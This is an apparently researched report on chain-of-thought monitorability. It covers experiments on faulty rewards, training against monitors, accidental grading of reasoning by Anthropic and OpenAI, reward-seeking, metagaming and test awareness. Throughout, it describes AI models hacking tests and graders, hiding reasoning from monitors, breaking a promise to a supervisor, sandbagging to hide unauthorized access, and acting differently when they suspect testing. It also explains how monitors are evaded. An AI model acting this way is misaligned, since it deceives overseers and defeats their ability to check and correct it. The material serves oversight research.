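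When the added information concerned the user's views, no model's score fell by more than 0.08, even though some chains of thought were up to 70% shorter. When it was a misleading hint in a medical question, most scores fell by 0.1 or less. But under the strictest length limit, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, one of them from 0.87 to 0.62. The size of the drop depended on how much training had shortened a model's usual reasoning, and scores fell more for some models with fairly long chains of thought than for others with shorter ones.

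In 11 of 15 settings, brevity training also made the chain of thought less useful for predicting how a model would answer a similar question, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent. One model originally predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its chain of thought still presented glucose as the main factor, so anyone who relied on that explanation would have overestimated how closely the model followed it.

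### When the task reward is faulty

A reward can affect the chain of thought without depending on it, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned in 2025. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when a model's task reward is wrong. They trained three models on three tasks, using a correct reward and a faulty one for each task. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit, but the faulty reward favoured answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model scored two answers that people liked equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude, and the faulty reward favoured the Gemini answer. In the third, the faulty reward went to code that passed some but not all of its tests.

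On average, models trained on faulty rewards hacked 87% of the time, compared with 5% for those trained on correct ones. Although no monitor influenced the training, a monitor reading the chains of thought flagged only 18% of the hacks. The models mostly reasoned about what the prompt asked for and then did what the reward favoured. A stronger monitor helped only a little. Removing the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted the instructions, didn't solve the problem.

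This differs from OpenAI's experiment, where the monitor caught almost every hack until its verdict became part of the reward. The tasks may explain the difference. Editing a test file takes some planning, whereas a model can write too much or favour one company's answers without reasoning about it first.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to find out what the reward favours and teach the model to state it. They show a second language model high-scoring and low-scoring answers from the first training run and ask it to describe what the reward seems to favour. They keep the description that most improves an untrained model's score. Then they restart the training, adding the description to the prompt in half the attempts. The model learns from all the attempts as if the description had not been there, so it later mentions the reward without being prompted.

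The method increased the share of flagged hacks from 18% to 85%. The average hacking rate fell only slightly, from 87% to 79%, so the method mainly makes hacking visible, and a developer would still have to correct the reward. The monitor also raised more false alarms, especially about correctly trained models in the task of scoring two answers.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the outcome

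Developers can also reward a chain of thought for being informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues do this in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose a model hacks half its tasks and solves the other half honestly. Before reading anything, a monitor is as uncertain as about a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the model always writes one kind of text before a hack and another before an honest solution, reading the text removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If it writes the same text either way, the mutual information is 0. If the text matches the behaviour 90% of the time, the uncertainty left after reading it is

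−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and the mutual information is the remaining 0.53 bits.

To turn this into a reward, Anwar and colleagues have the model attempt each task 16 times. They compare how likely an output is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is on average after all 16:

log P(output | its own reasoning) − log (average of P(output | reasoning) over the 16 attempts)

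In the example, an output that matches its text scores log₂ (0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85 bits, and one that doesn't match scores log₂ (0.1 / 0.5), or about −2.3 bits. A model that writes the same text every time scores 0. Calculating this score doesn't require labeled hacks.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a chain of thought can help a monitor only if it has some mutual information with the output. But mutual information isn't enough, because the chain of thought might reveal which variable names a program will use and nothing about whether the program is a hack.

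Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three tasks with loopholes. In the coding task, the model earned the reward by passing two visible tests, while a third was hidden. In the maths task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the grader checked only that the result was valid Lean, whatever it meant.

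| Task | Reward | Hacks | Correct solutions | Monitor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task only | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% |
| Coding | Task and monitor's approval | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% |
| Coding | Both, plus mutual information | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% |
| Maths | Task only | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% |
| Maths | Task and monitor's approval | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Maths | Both, plus mutual information | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% |
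| Lean | Task only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Lean | Task and monitor's approval | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Lean | Both, plus mutual information | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% |

In maths and Lean, the monitor did badly even when its verdict did not affect the reward, as in Yan and Hewitt's experiments. Rewarding its approval made it less accurate in all three tasks. Adding mutual information greatly reduced hacking, probably because a hack preceded by unrelated reasoning no longer earned the full reward.

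The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that the monitor still worked. With mutual information in the reward, hacks were rare enough that a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right 88% of the time in coding, 99% in maths and 74% in Lean. The real monitor was about as accurate in coding and less accurate in maths and Lean. Better evidence comes from a separate model that rated, from 0 to 4, how fully each chain of thought covered the steps behind the answer. In coding, the average rose from 1.7 with the monitor's approval in the reward to 2.6 once mutual information was added. In Lean, it rose from 1.0 to 2.5, but in maths it barely changed.

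A model could try to earn this reward dishonestly by copying its answer into its reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues removed copied passages, the monitor's accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points. They also told a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the reward worked and how to exploit it, but it openly tried to in only about 1% of attempts.

A harder test used simple equations and rewarded a small model for finding the right answer while convincing the monitor that it would get the wrong one. With mutual information added to the reward, one of five runs stopped misleading the monitor and three still misled it some of the time. The fifth produced reasoning that the monitor couldn't interpret, and it had the highest mutual information of any run even though it did badly at the equations. The mutual information reward measures how informative the text is to the model itself, so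 it can't rule out a private code. Measuring how informative the text is to another model might help, but the researchers haven't tried this.

### Restoring what training has hidden

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, several of the same researchers (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mutual information could repair a model after other training had made it harder to monitor. They added a stage of training with mutual information as the only reward and concentrated on the least informative chains of thought. They also penalized the model if the same reasoning started to lead to different outputs, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

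The experiment began with a coding model that had learned to evade a monitor. Of its solutions, 86.3% were hacks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those. After the extra training, 26.6% were hacks, and the monitor caught 37.4% of them. The share of correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and the false alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty for changing what the reasoning led to, the monitor caught more than half the hacks but also flagged a fifth of the solutions that weren't hacks.

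Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such training can work. It can cause "revelation", where the model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows what it is doing, or "replacement", where both the reasoning and the behaviour change. To tell which had happened, they compared the model before and after training, combining the chains of thought of one version with the coding behaviour of the other. Most of the improvement was replacement, since it came from new reasoning that would also have led the old version to write correct code. However, the hacks that remained were also easier to detect.

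The method also worked on a customer-support model that had never trained against a monitor. Its developers had trained it on documents that taught it to conceal product defects and described a monitor that would look for such concealment. The model denied 55.6% of defects, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After the extra training, it denied 24.5% of defects, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. In a third test, on a model trained to reason briefly, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in reasoning length.

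All three tests used models in which someone had deliberately caused the problem. Nobody has shown that the method works on problems that arise on their own in stronger models, or that its effects survive further training.

### What a quiet monitor means

A developer who trains a model against a monitor will usually see fewer alarms. The coding model that had learned to evade its monitor shows how little this can mean. When the monitor accepted a solution, the probability that it was a hack was

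(0.863 × 0.986) / (0.863 × 0.986 + 0.137 × 0.971) ≈ 86%,

the same as before the monitor had read anything. If it had caught 95% of hacks with the same rate of false alarms, its acceptance would have lowered the probability to about 25%. The overall number of alarms is even more misleading. This monitor flagged about 1.6% of all solutions, while a completely honest model with the same false-alarm rate would have had 2.9% flagged.

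Even runs of the same training program can differ in this respect. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems with one visible test and two hidden ones. The usual hack is to write code that works only for the visible test, and a model can decide on this almost immediately. They therefore used a monitor to penalize the model for settling on its answer too early. The monitor cut off each chain of thought partway, had the model answer from there, and checked whether it gave the same program as in the full attempt. One version did this at five points and the other at a single point, a quarter of the way through.

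They ran each version three times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. All six runs ended with a median score of zero, which looks like success. But the hidden tests showed that the model hacked 9% to 16% of its solutions in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three. Among the single-point runs, the one with the most hacking had the lowest average score.

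This monitor measures when the model settles on an answer and doesn't look for suspicious content, so a low score may only mean that the model chose the hack later. The penalty also made low scores easy to reach. Three runs per version show that both outcomes can occur, but not how often. The runs with little hacking might also have changed later, since one of the other runs changed only at step 96 of 120.

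A low monitor score can also mean that the monitor isn't working. Zhou and Tao tested a probe that reads the model's internal activations and had passed the same preliminary check as the other monitors. During training, however, the program applied the probe at a different point in the text from where they had validated it. Its score was near zero from the first step, and the model hacked in more than 95% of its solutions in all three runs. These runs don't show how well a properly applied probe would work.

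Other studies suggest that the result of training against such detectors depends on the training setup. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that lie detectors reduced deception when they caught most lies, when the model learned from answers collected beforehand, and when a strong penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study of coding tasks, found that a model trained this way may stay honest or may learn to evade the detector. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes such evasion as a case of Goodhart's law. Reading activations therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because a detector's score is also a proxy that a model can learn to exploit.

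To tell these cases apart, a developer needs a measure of behaviour that isn't part of the reward, such as hidden tests or a check that undoes changes to the visible tests. In Zhou and Tao's runs with little hacking, 70% to 79% of the solutions that passed the visible tests also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs with heavy hacking. The monitor's median score was the same in both groups.

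Such a measure detects only what it tests for, so Baker and colleagues' check could miss a solution with the expected answers written into it, and a program that passes two hidden tests may still fail a third. With a reliable measure for every task, developers could train against a monitor and stop before the model learned to evade the monitor, but nobody has such a measure for many complicated tasks. Baker and colleagues therefore consider it safer to leave the chain of thought out of the reward. This takes some care, since developers have also accidentally let graders see the chain of thought in commercial training.

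## When graders saw the reasoning by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a policy of not using the chain of thought to determine rewards in training. In the spring of 2026, each disclosed that some graders had seen it anyway during the training of models that customers were already using. Neither company had planned this as an experiment, so they had to work out afterwards whether the models had learned to hide anything as a result.

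### Anthropic's leaks

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card (a report on model testing) for Claude Opus 4.5, clarifying that it still did not train on the chain of thought. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had broken this rule for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of the model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks, the code that calculated the reward had access to the chain of thought. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

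*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, lists two earlier mistakes of this kind. Graders saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't settled whether it wanted to prevent this. A separate error let graders see the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training.

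Showing graders the reasoning matters only if the reasoning affects the score. A script that only checks whether the model saved a file in the right folder gives the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand. But in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, a kind of reward model. Readers of Redwood's post disagreed about how much this mattered. One argued that these tasks reward only a correct result, so the reasoning was irrelevant. Another replied that a model grading the attempt would naturally mark down a stated plan to cheat, even if its instructions mentioned only the result. The model being trained could then score higher by leaving the plan out, as in OpenAI's deliberate experiment.

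Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without being caught, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the attempts that had long chains of thought, while earlier models almost never succeeded. Mythos Preview was also much more capable in general, so the increase may have had nothing to do with the error. In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning about maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. This suggests that it wasn't hiding information in its exact wording, but the test couldn't show whether the model had left anything out of its reasoning.

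Anthropic admitted that it kept finding leaks after it thought almost all of them were gone. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes new estimates that the company published in August, which were 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, 0.2% for Opus 4.6, and 2.7% for the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5. All were lower bounds. They cover only leaking attempts that Anthropic trained on, which may be why the figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April.

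According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as the model's SHADE-Arena results suggested, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. A comparison of two other models is evidence against such damage. A reader of Redwood's post quoted Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.8, which had much less exposure than Opus 4.7, was about as likely to complete secret tasks undetected and did about as well on tests of monitorability. But if Opus 4.8 learned partly from the transcripts of exposed models, it could have picked up their habits, and this comparison would not reveal the damage.

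### How OpenAI looked for damage

In early May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had found "a limited amount of accidental CoT grading which affected released models", in a post that traeai (2026) reproduces. It found this by building a program that detects when graders, which were language models, can see the chain of thought (CoT), then running the program on past training runs.

Before publishing its analysis, OpenAI sent a draft to Redwood. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. The exposure also affected GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI looked for damage in four ways:

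- It compared a grader that could see the reasoning with one that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it but had slightly different instructions.
- It tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training. The score stayed fairly constant.
- It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
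- It ran experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought, for example by making it sound more confident. The amounts it tried were not enough, although all but one of the experiments exposed more samples to this pressure than the training of any affected model had.

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. The rerun is the closest of these tests to a controlled experiment. A steady score during training is weaker evidence, because other parts of the training could have raised monitorability while the exposure lowered it.

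### What Redwood accepted and what it left open

Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused, because a large effect would probably have shown up. But a small effect on something the tests didn't measure could still have done serious damage.

Suppose two graders disagree about 3% of attempts merely because their instructions are worded differently. If seeing the reasoning changed the score in 1% of attempts, comparing a grader that saw it with one that didn't might not detect the change. Redwood suggested a more sensitive measure, which averages the scores over several versions of the instructions, then divides the difference between graders with and without access to the reasoning by the standard deviation of the reward.

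Even 1% could be a lot of training. Redwood guessed that the whole reinforcement learning run might have involved ten trillion tokens. The affected part would then be

1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens.

Redwood thought this was plausibly more reinforcement learning than almost any published study has used to measure how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the true size of the run but treats it as a commercial secret.

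Redwood also described how all the tests could miss the damage. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, and that the grader lowered the score only in those. It would then have lowered the score in 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts, or 15 in every million. (The review prints a figure ten times higher.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal but otherwise reason as before, so its monitorability score wouldn't change. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood roughly estimated a 3% chance that the exposure had taught the affected models to suppress such goals or other worrying thoughts.

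Even then, a monitor would probably catch the model planning something harmful, because the model would have to reason about the plan. But developers would lose the stray remarks that could warn them of a bad goal before the model acted on it. The model might also do harm that required no written reasoning, or pass its habits on to later models trained on its output.

OpenAI's experiments don't settle this, because different features of a chain of thought may change at different speeds. A model might need a lot of training to sound more confident but much less to drop a remark it rarely makes. Redwood suggested repeating the experiments with features that might take less training to change.

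How convincing the analysis is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood found the analysis very reasonable if the missing details were favourable, but not at all convincing if OpenAI had selected the evidence to reassure people. OpenAI answered the most important of Redwood's questions by adding information to the post.

### How far models control their reasoning

The effect may have been small partly because models have had little control over what they write in their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence. The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the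 time. They often kept failing even after writing in their chains of thought that they were not complying.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but models had less of it when they reasoned for longer. One small open model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models somebody was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI used a program to search for prompts that would increase control, but the gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

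If a model almost always writes down its plans to cheat, a grader can rarely reward it for leaving them out. But the test measures whether models can follow instructions about their reasoning, not what they can learn through millions of rewarded attempts. OpenAI cautions that direct pressure on the chain of thought could damage monitorability even in models with little control over their reasoning.

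An exercise at Anthropic shows how much repeated feedback can help a model hide reward hacking. Researchers took transcripts of hacks that a training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make the monitor less likely to notice. With a single try, detection rates fell, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough for it to count as a severe problem. When the researchers allowed up to 50 edits and let the model read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically harsh because the company does not train against the monitor.

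Some models also seem to be gaining control over their reasoning text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested, both at controlling its reasoning text and at completing secret tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If the trend continues, the same amount of accidental grading of reasoning could do more harm to later models.

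### Comparing the accidents with the experiments

In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the monitor checked every attempt for signs of hacking and could take away the whole reward. The accidental exposure was much narrower. The affected OpenAI grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to its scores. More of Mythos Preview's attempts were exposed, but Anthropic hasn't said how often the reasoning changed a score.

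Redwood offers a rough rule for combining the amount of exposure with the strength of the pressure. If the reasoning causes only a ten-thousandth as much variation in the reward as everything else together, ten million exposed attempts should change the chain of thought about as much as 1,000 attempts in which the reward depends on the reasoning alone. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this rule, but notes that the companies probably know much more about it. By this rule, a tiny influence in a huge training run can matter as much as a strong influence in a small experiment, so the percentage of exposed attempts isn't enough to estimate the harm.

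What the grader rewarded also matters, because the harm in Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments came from rewards that conflicted with the task reward.

### Preventing another accident

Redwood was more worried about Anthropic's procedures than about the immediate damage. Anthropic was not relying much on the chain of thought for its safety claims at the time, and the affected models were not yet very dangerous. But developers will increasingly let AI systems build and test new models. If a company can't reliably hide text from a grader, outsiders have less reason to trust its other safety tests.

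Redwood speculated that several teams had been building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking what the graders could see. It suggested having somebody inspect 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of them included the reasoning, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%.

For the earlier error, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, the chance would have been at most about 1%. An automated test would work better for an error this rare. A program could take recorded attempts, change only the chain of thought, and check whether the reward changed. Redwood estimated that noticing the larger error should have taken one person a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of weeks.

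In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI's disclosure showed that this praise was premature, and the review applied the same criticism to both companies. The review added that OpenAI's detection program might reliably solve this particular problem, but AI companies also need to catch similar mistakes before they affect several generations of models.

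The review also warned against focusing only on accidental grading, because developers often train new models on the output of old ones. A new model can therefore inherit reasoning that hides things even if no grader ever sees that model's chain of thought. Anthropic acknowledges this risk for Mythos Preview. Early in training, the model learned from transcripts of previous models, which had learned from older ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

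Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that, for Anthropic's models, indirect pressure from rewards for the final answer matters more than the accidents. These models sometimes do their thinking in the answer itself and don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answer. Greenblatt guesses that they reveal considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do.

Detecting damage, whatever its cause, requires regular measurements. OpenAI introduced a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It has since released data and code so that other developers can run the tests, and added results to the system cards of models going back to o3. It also promised to report how well each new frontier model can control its chain of thought, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Such reports can reveal a decline like the one OpenAI later disclosed for GPT-6 Astra, but they don't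 identify the cause.

According to a report carried by Webull, Anthropic has introduced new controls intended to keep exposure below 0.1% of attempts. That limit is ten times the share affected by the first error in Opus 4.6. Redwood thought that error could have influenced the model's behaviour because it came so late in training.

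## Models that reason about their graders

A model can reason about its grader even if no grader sees its chain of thought. Training strengthens whatever scores well, and working out what the grader checks helps a model score well on almost any task. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt described a grader that gave points for even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training ignored the user's request and answered 4.

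Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They also count a monitor in everyday use as a grader. A model with high scores isn't necessarily reward-seeking, because it can learn high-scoring habits without representing a grader. It is reward-seeking only if changing its beliefs about the grader would change its behaviour.

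### Changing what a model believes

The obvious test is to tell the model in the prompt what the grader prefers, but a capable model may not believe the claim or may suspect a test. When the researchers showed GPT-5.5 a grader whose preferences conflicted with the users', it concluded that this was a test and wrote its code the way the users preferred. It might have cared about the users, or it might have guessed that the real grader would reward siding with them.

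The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of news articles, memos and academic papers set in a world where, for example, OpenAI's grader scores list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) higher than ordinary loops. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on that information, so the model being trained has no example to imitate.

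A single new belief would still leave the result ambiguous. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Early experiments had this problem. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law and switched to comprehensions.

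So the researchers train two copies of each model. The first learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the second learns the reverse. They then calculate

grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy's code − share in the second copy's code.

A model that writes comprehensions 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second has a gap of 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that serves users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both the grader's and the users' preferences would have a gap near zero. Neither preference appears in the prompt, so the model isn't simply following instructions.

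The researchers did the same with two other matters of style, quotation marks and error handling. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation, and also compared these other parties with each other. If a model had merely become more responsive to any authority it had read about, the gaps between these other parties would grow too. Each side of a comparison got the same number of documents and almost exactly the same amount of text.

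To check that the method finds the right target, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified all three targets correctly. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that its training hadn't fully overcome the original model's tendency to favour the grader.

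They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. This training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to cheat that way.

### Four stages of o3's training

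Apollo Research and OpenAI then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run that helped produce o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew from the first checkpoint to the last, while the gaps among the other parties changed comparatively little. The gap with the grader clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

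A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a test of honesty, in which a model can finish a programming task only by using a restricted tool. To get the rights it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

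| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Because a share near 0 or 100% has little room to move, the paper reports most of its results in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, the late gap is

ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 4.2,

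compared with about 0.7 for the early checkpoint.

Before the extra training, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time. One copy then learned that the leadership demanded honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, and it broke its promise about as often as before. A second copy learned that the grader rewarded honesty but the leadership wanted the task finished, and it kept its promise nine times in ten. Somebody who watched only the second copy could easily conclude that it valued honesty. Another test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

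The researchers examined several other explanations for the change, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for it. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and teaching a model new beliefs may alter it in other ways. A gap of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked and models don't always recall the new beliefs during a task.

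### Reasons for pleasing a grader

Thinking about the grader can be part of doing a task well. Instructions are rarely complete, and the tests that come with a programming problem may be the most exact description of what the user wants. A programmer who considers what those tests check may write better code.

Setting the grader against users weakens this innocent explanation, because the model has learned that users want the opposite, but it doesn't rule it out. If code must pass an automatic style check before anyone can use it, using the quotation marks the checker accepts is sensible even when users prefer the other kind. Breaking a promise to a supervisor is much harder to defend as an interpretation of what the task requires.

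A model that does put the grader first might value approval for its own sake, which the researchers call terminal reward-seeking. Or it might want approval to serve another goal, such as keeping developers from retraining it. This instrumental reward-seeking resembles the strategy of a robot that follows expected plans until its supervisor stops watching.

The tests don't distinguish instrumental reward-seekers from terminal ones, because both follow the grader whenever they believe one is present. Separating them would require changing what approval achieves, perhaps by convincing a model that its score won't affect its future. An instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to please the grader, while a terminal one would keep trying to please it. Developers couldn't rely on either kind when there is no grader.

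### Reasoning outside the story

Models also write about oversight in their chains of thought. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean a language model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario's story. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In one scenario, a late o3 checkpoint had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that somebody would be able to see the code it ran, and decided to obey.

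Metagaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may work out what the grader rewards and then do something else, and a reward-seeking model doesn't need to metagame if the scenario describes the grader.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the same training run as Højmark and colleagues. In alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero in capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test. The increase also appeared in a test where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. When asked afterwards, the model got no better at telling real conversations from tests, so it may just have become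 more inclined to raise the subject.

Incentives affected how often the model referred to evaluation. In one test, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment. Its references to evaluation increased over training in that test, but not in a second version where a low score would block deployment.

The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the scenario, which the researchers noticed only after reading many transcripts. A monitor that searched only for words like "grader" would have missed these references.

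Safety training didn't reliably remove metagaming. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of attempts at an impossible coding task. On the questions where a high score blocks deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI thinks the released model was at least partly trying to avoid the consequences of a high score.

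In the test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. This result is the hardest to interpret, even though it looks the best. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or to stop writing about oversight while still taking it into account. When the post appeared in March 2026, OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which.

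Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures include only metagaming that the models wrote down.

### Models that recognize a test

An evaluator learns little from good behaviour if the model behaves well because it recognizes the test. The released version of o3 occasionally wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and OpenAI found that this awareness affected how often it misbehaved. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

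A model that thinks about evaluators can also try to hide cheating from them. Apollo Research cites the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how the model got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. The model reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

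However, a model that suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily scheming. It may look for what researchers expect because it is eager to please them. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that strengthening patterns of internal activity linked to sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, increased its awareness of tests about as much as strengthening patterns linked to scheming did. Models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic also seemed better at noticing signs of a test.

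The written record often doesn't show why a model behaved well. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of test awareness in the sample, 42.6%, and a low rate of self-preserving behaviour, 12.7%. It may have had little inclination to protect itself, or it may have recognized the test and hidden the inclination.

### Reading and altering activations

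To find out whether a model's good behaviour depends on believing it is being tested, researchers can look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If they can find the pattern that represents being in a test, they can weaken it and check whether the good behaviour continues. If it stops, it depended on the belief, and if it continues, it is more trustworthy, provided that the change really altered what the model believed.

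*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built to read activations as text. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately.

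The researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. They used it to describe 50 random points in each of the model's responses, and counted a response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. By this standard, 4% of ordinary coding sessions were test-aware, which they treated as the noise level. The rate was above 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's written reasoning showed no suspicion.

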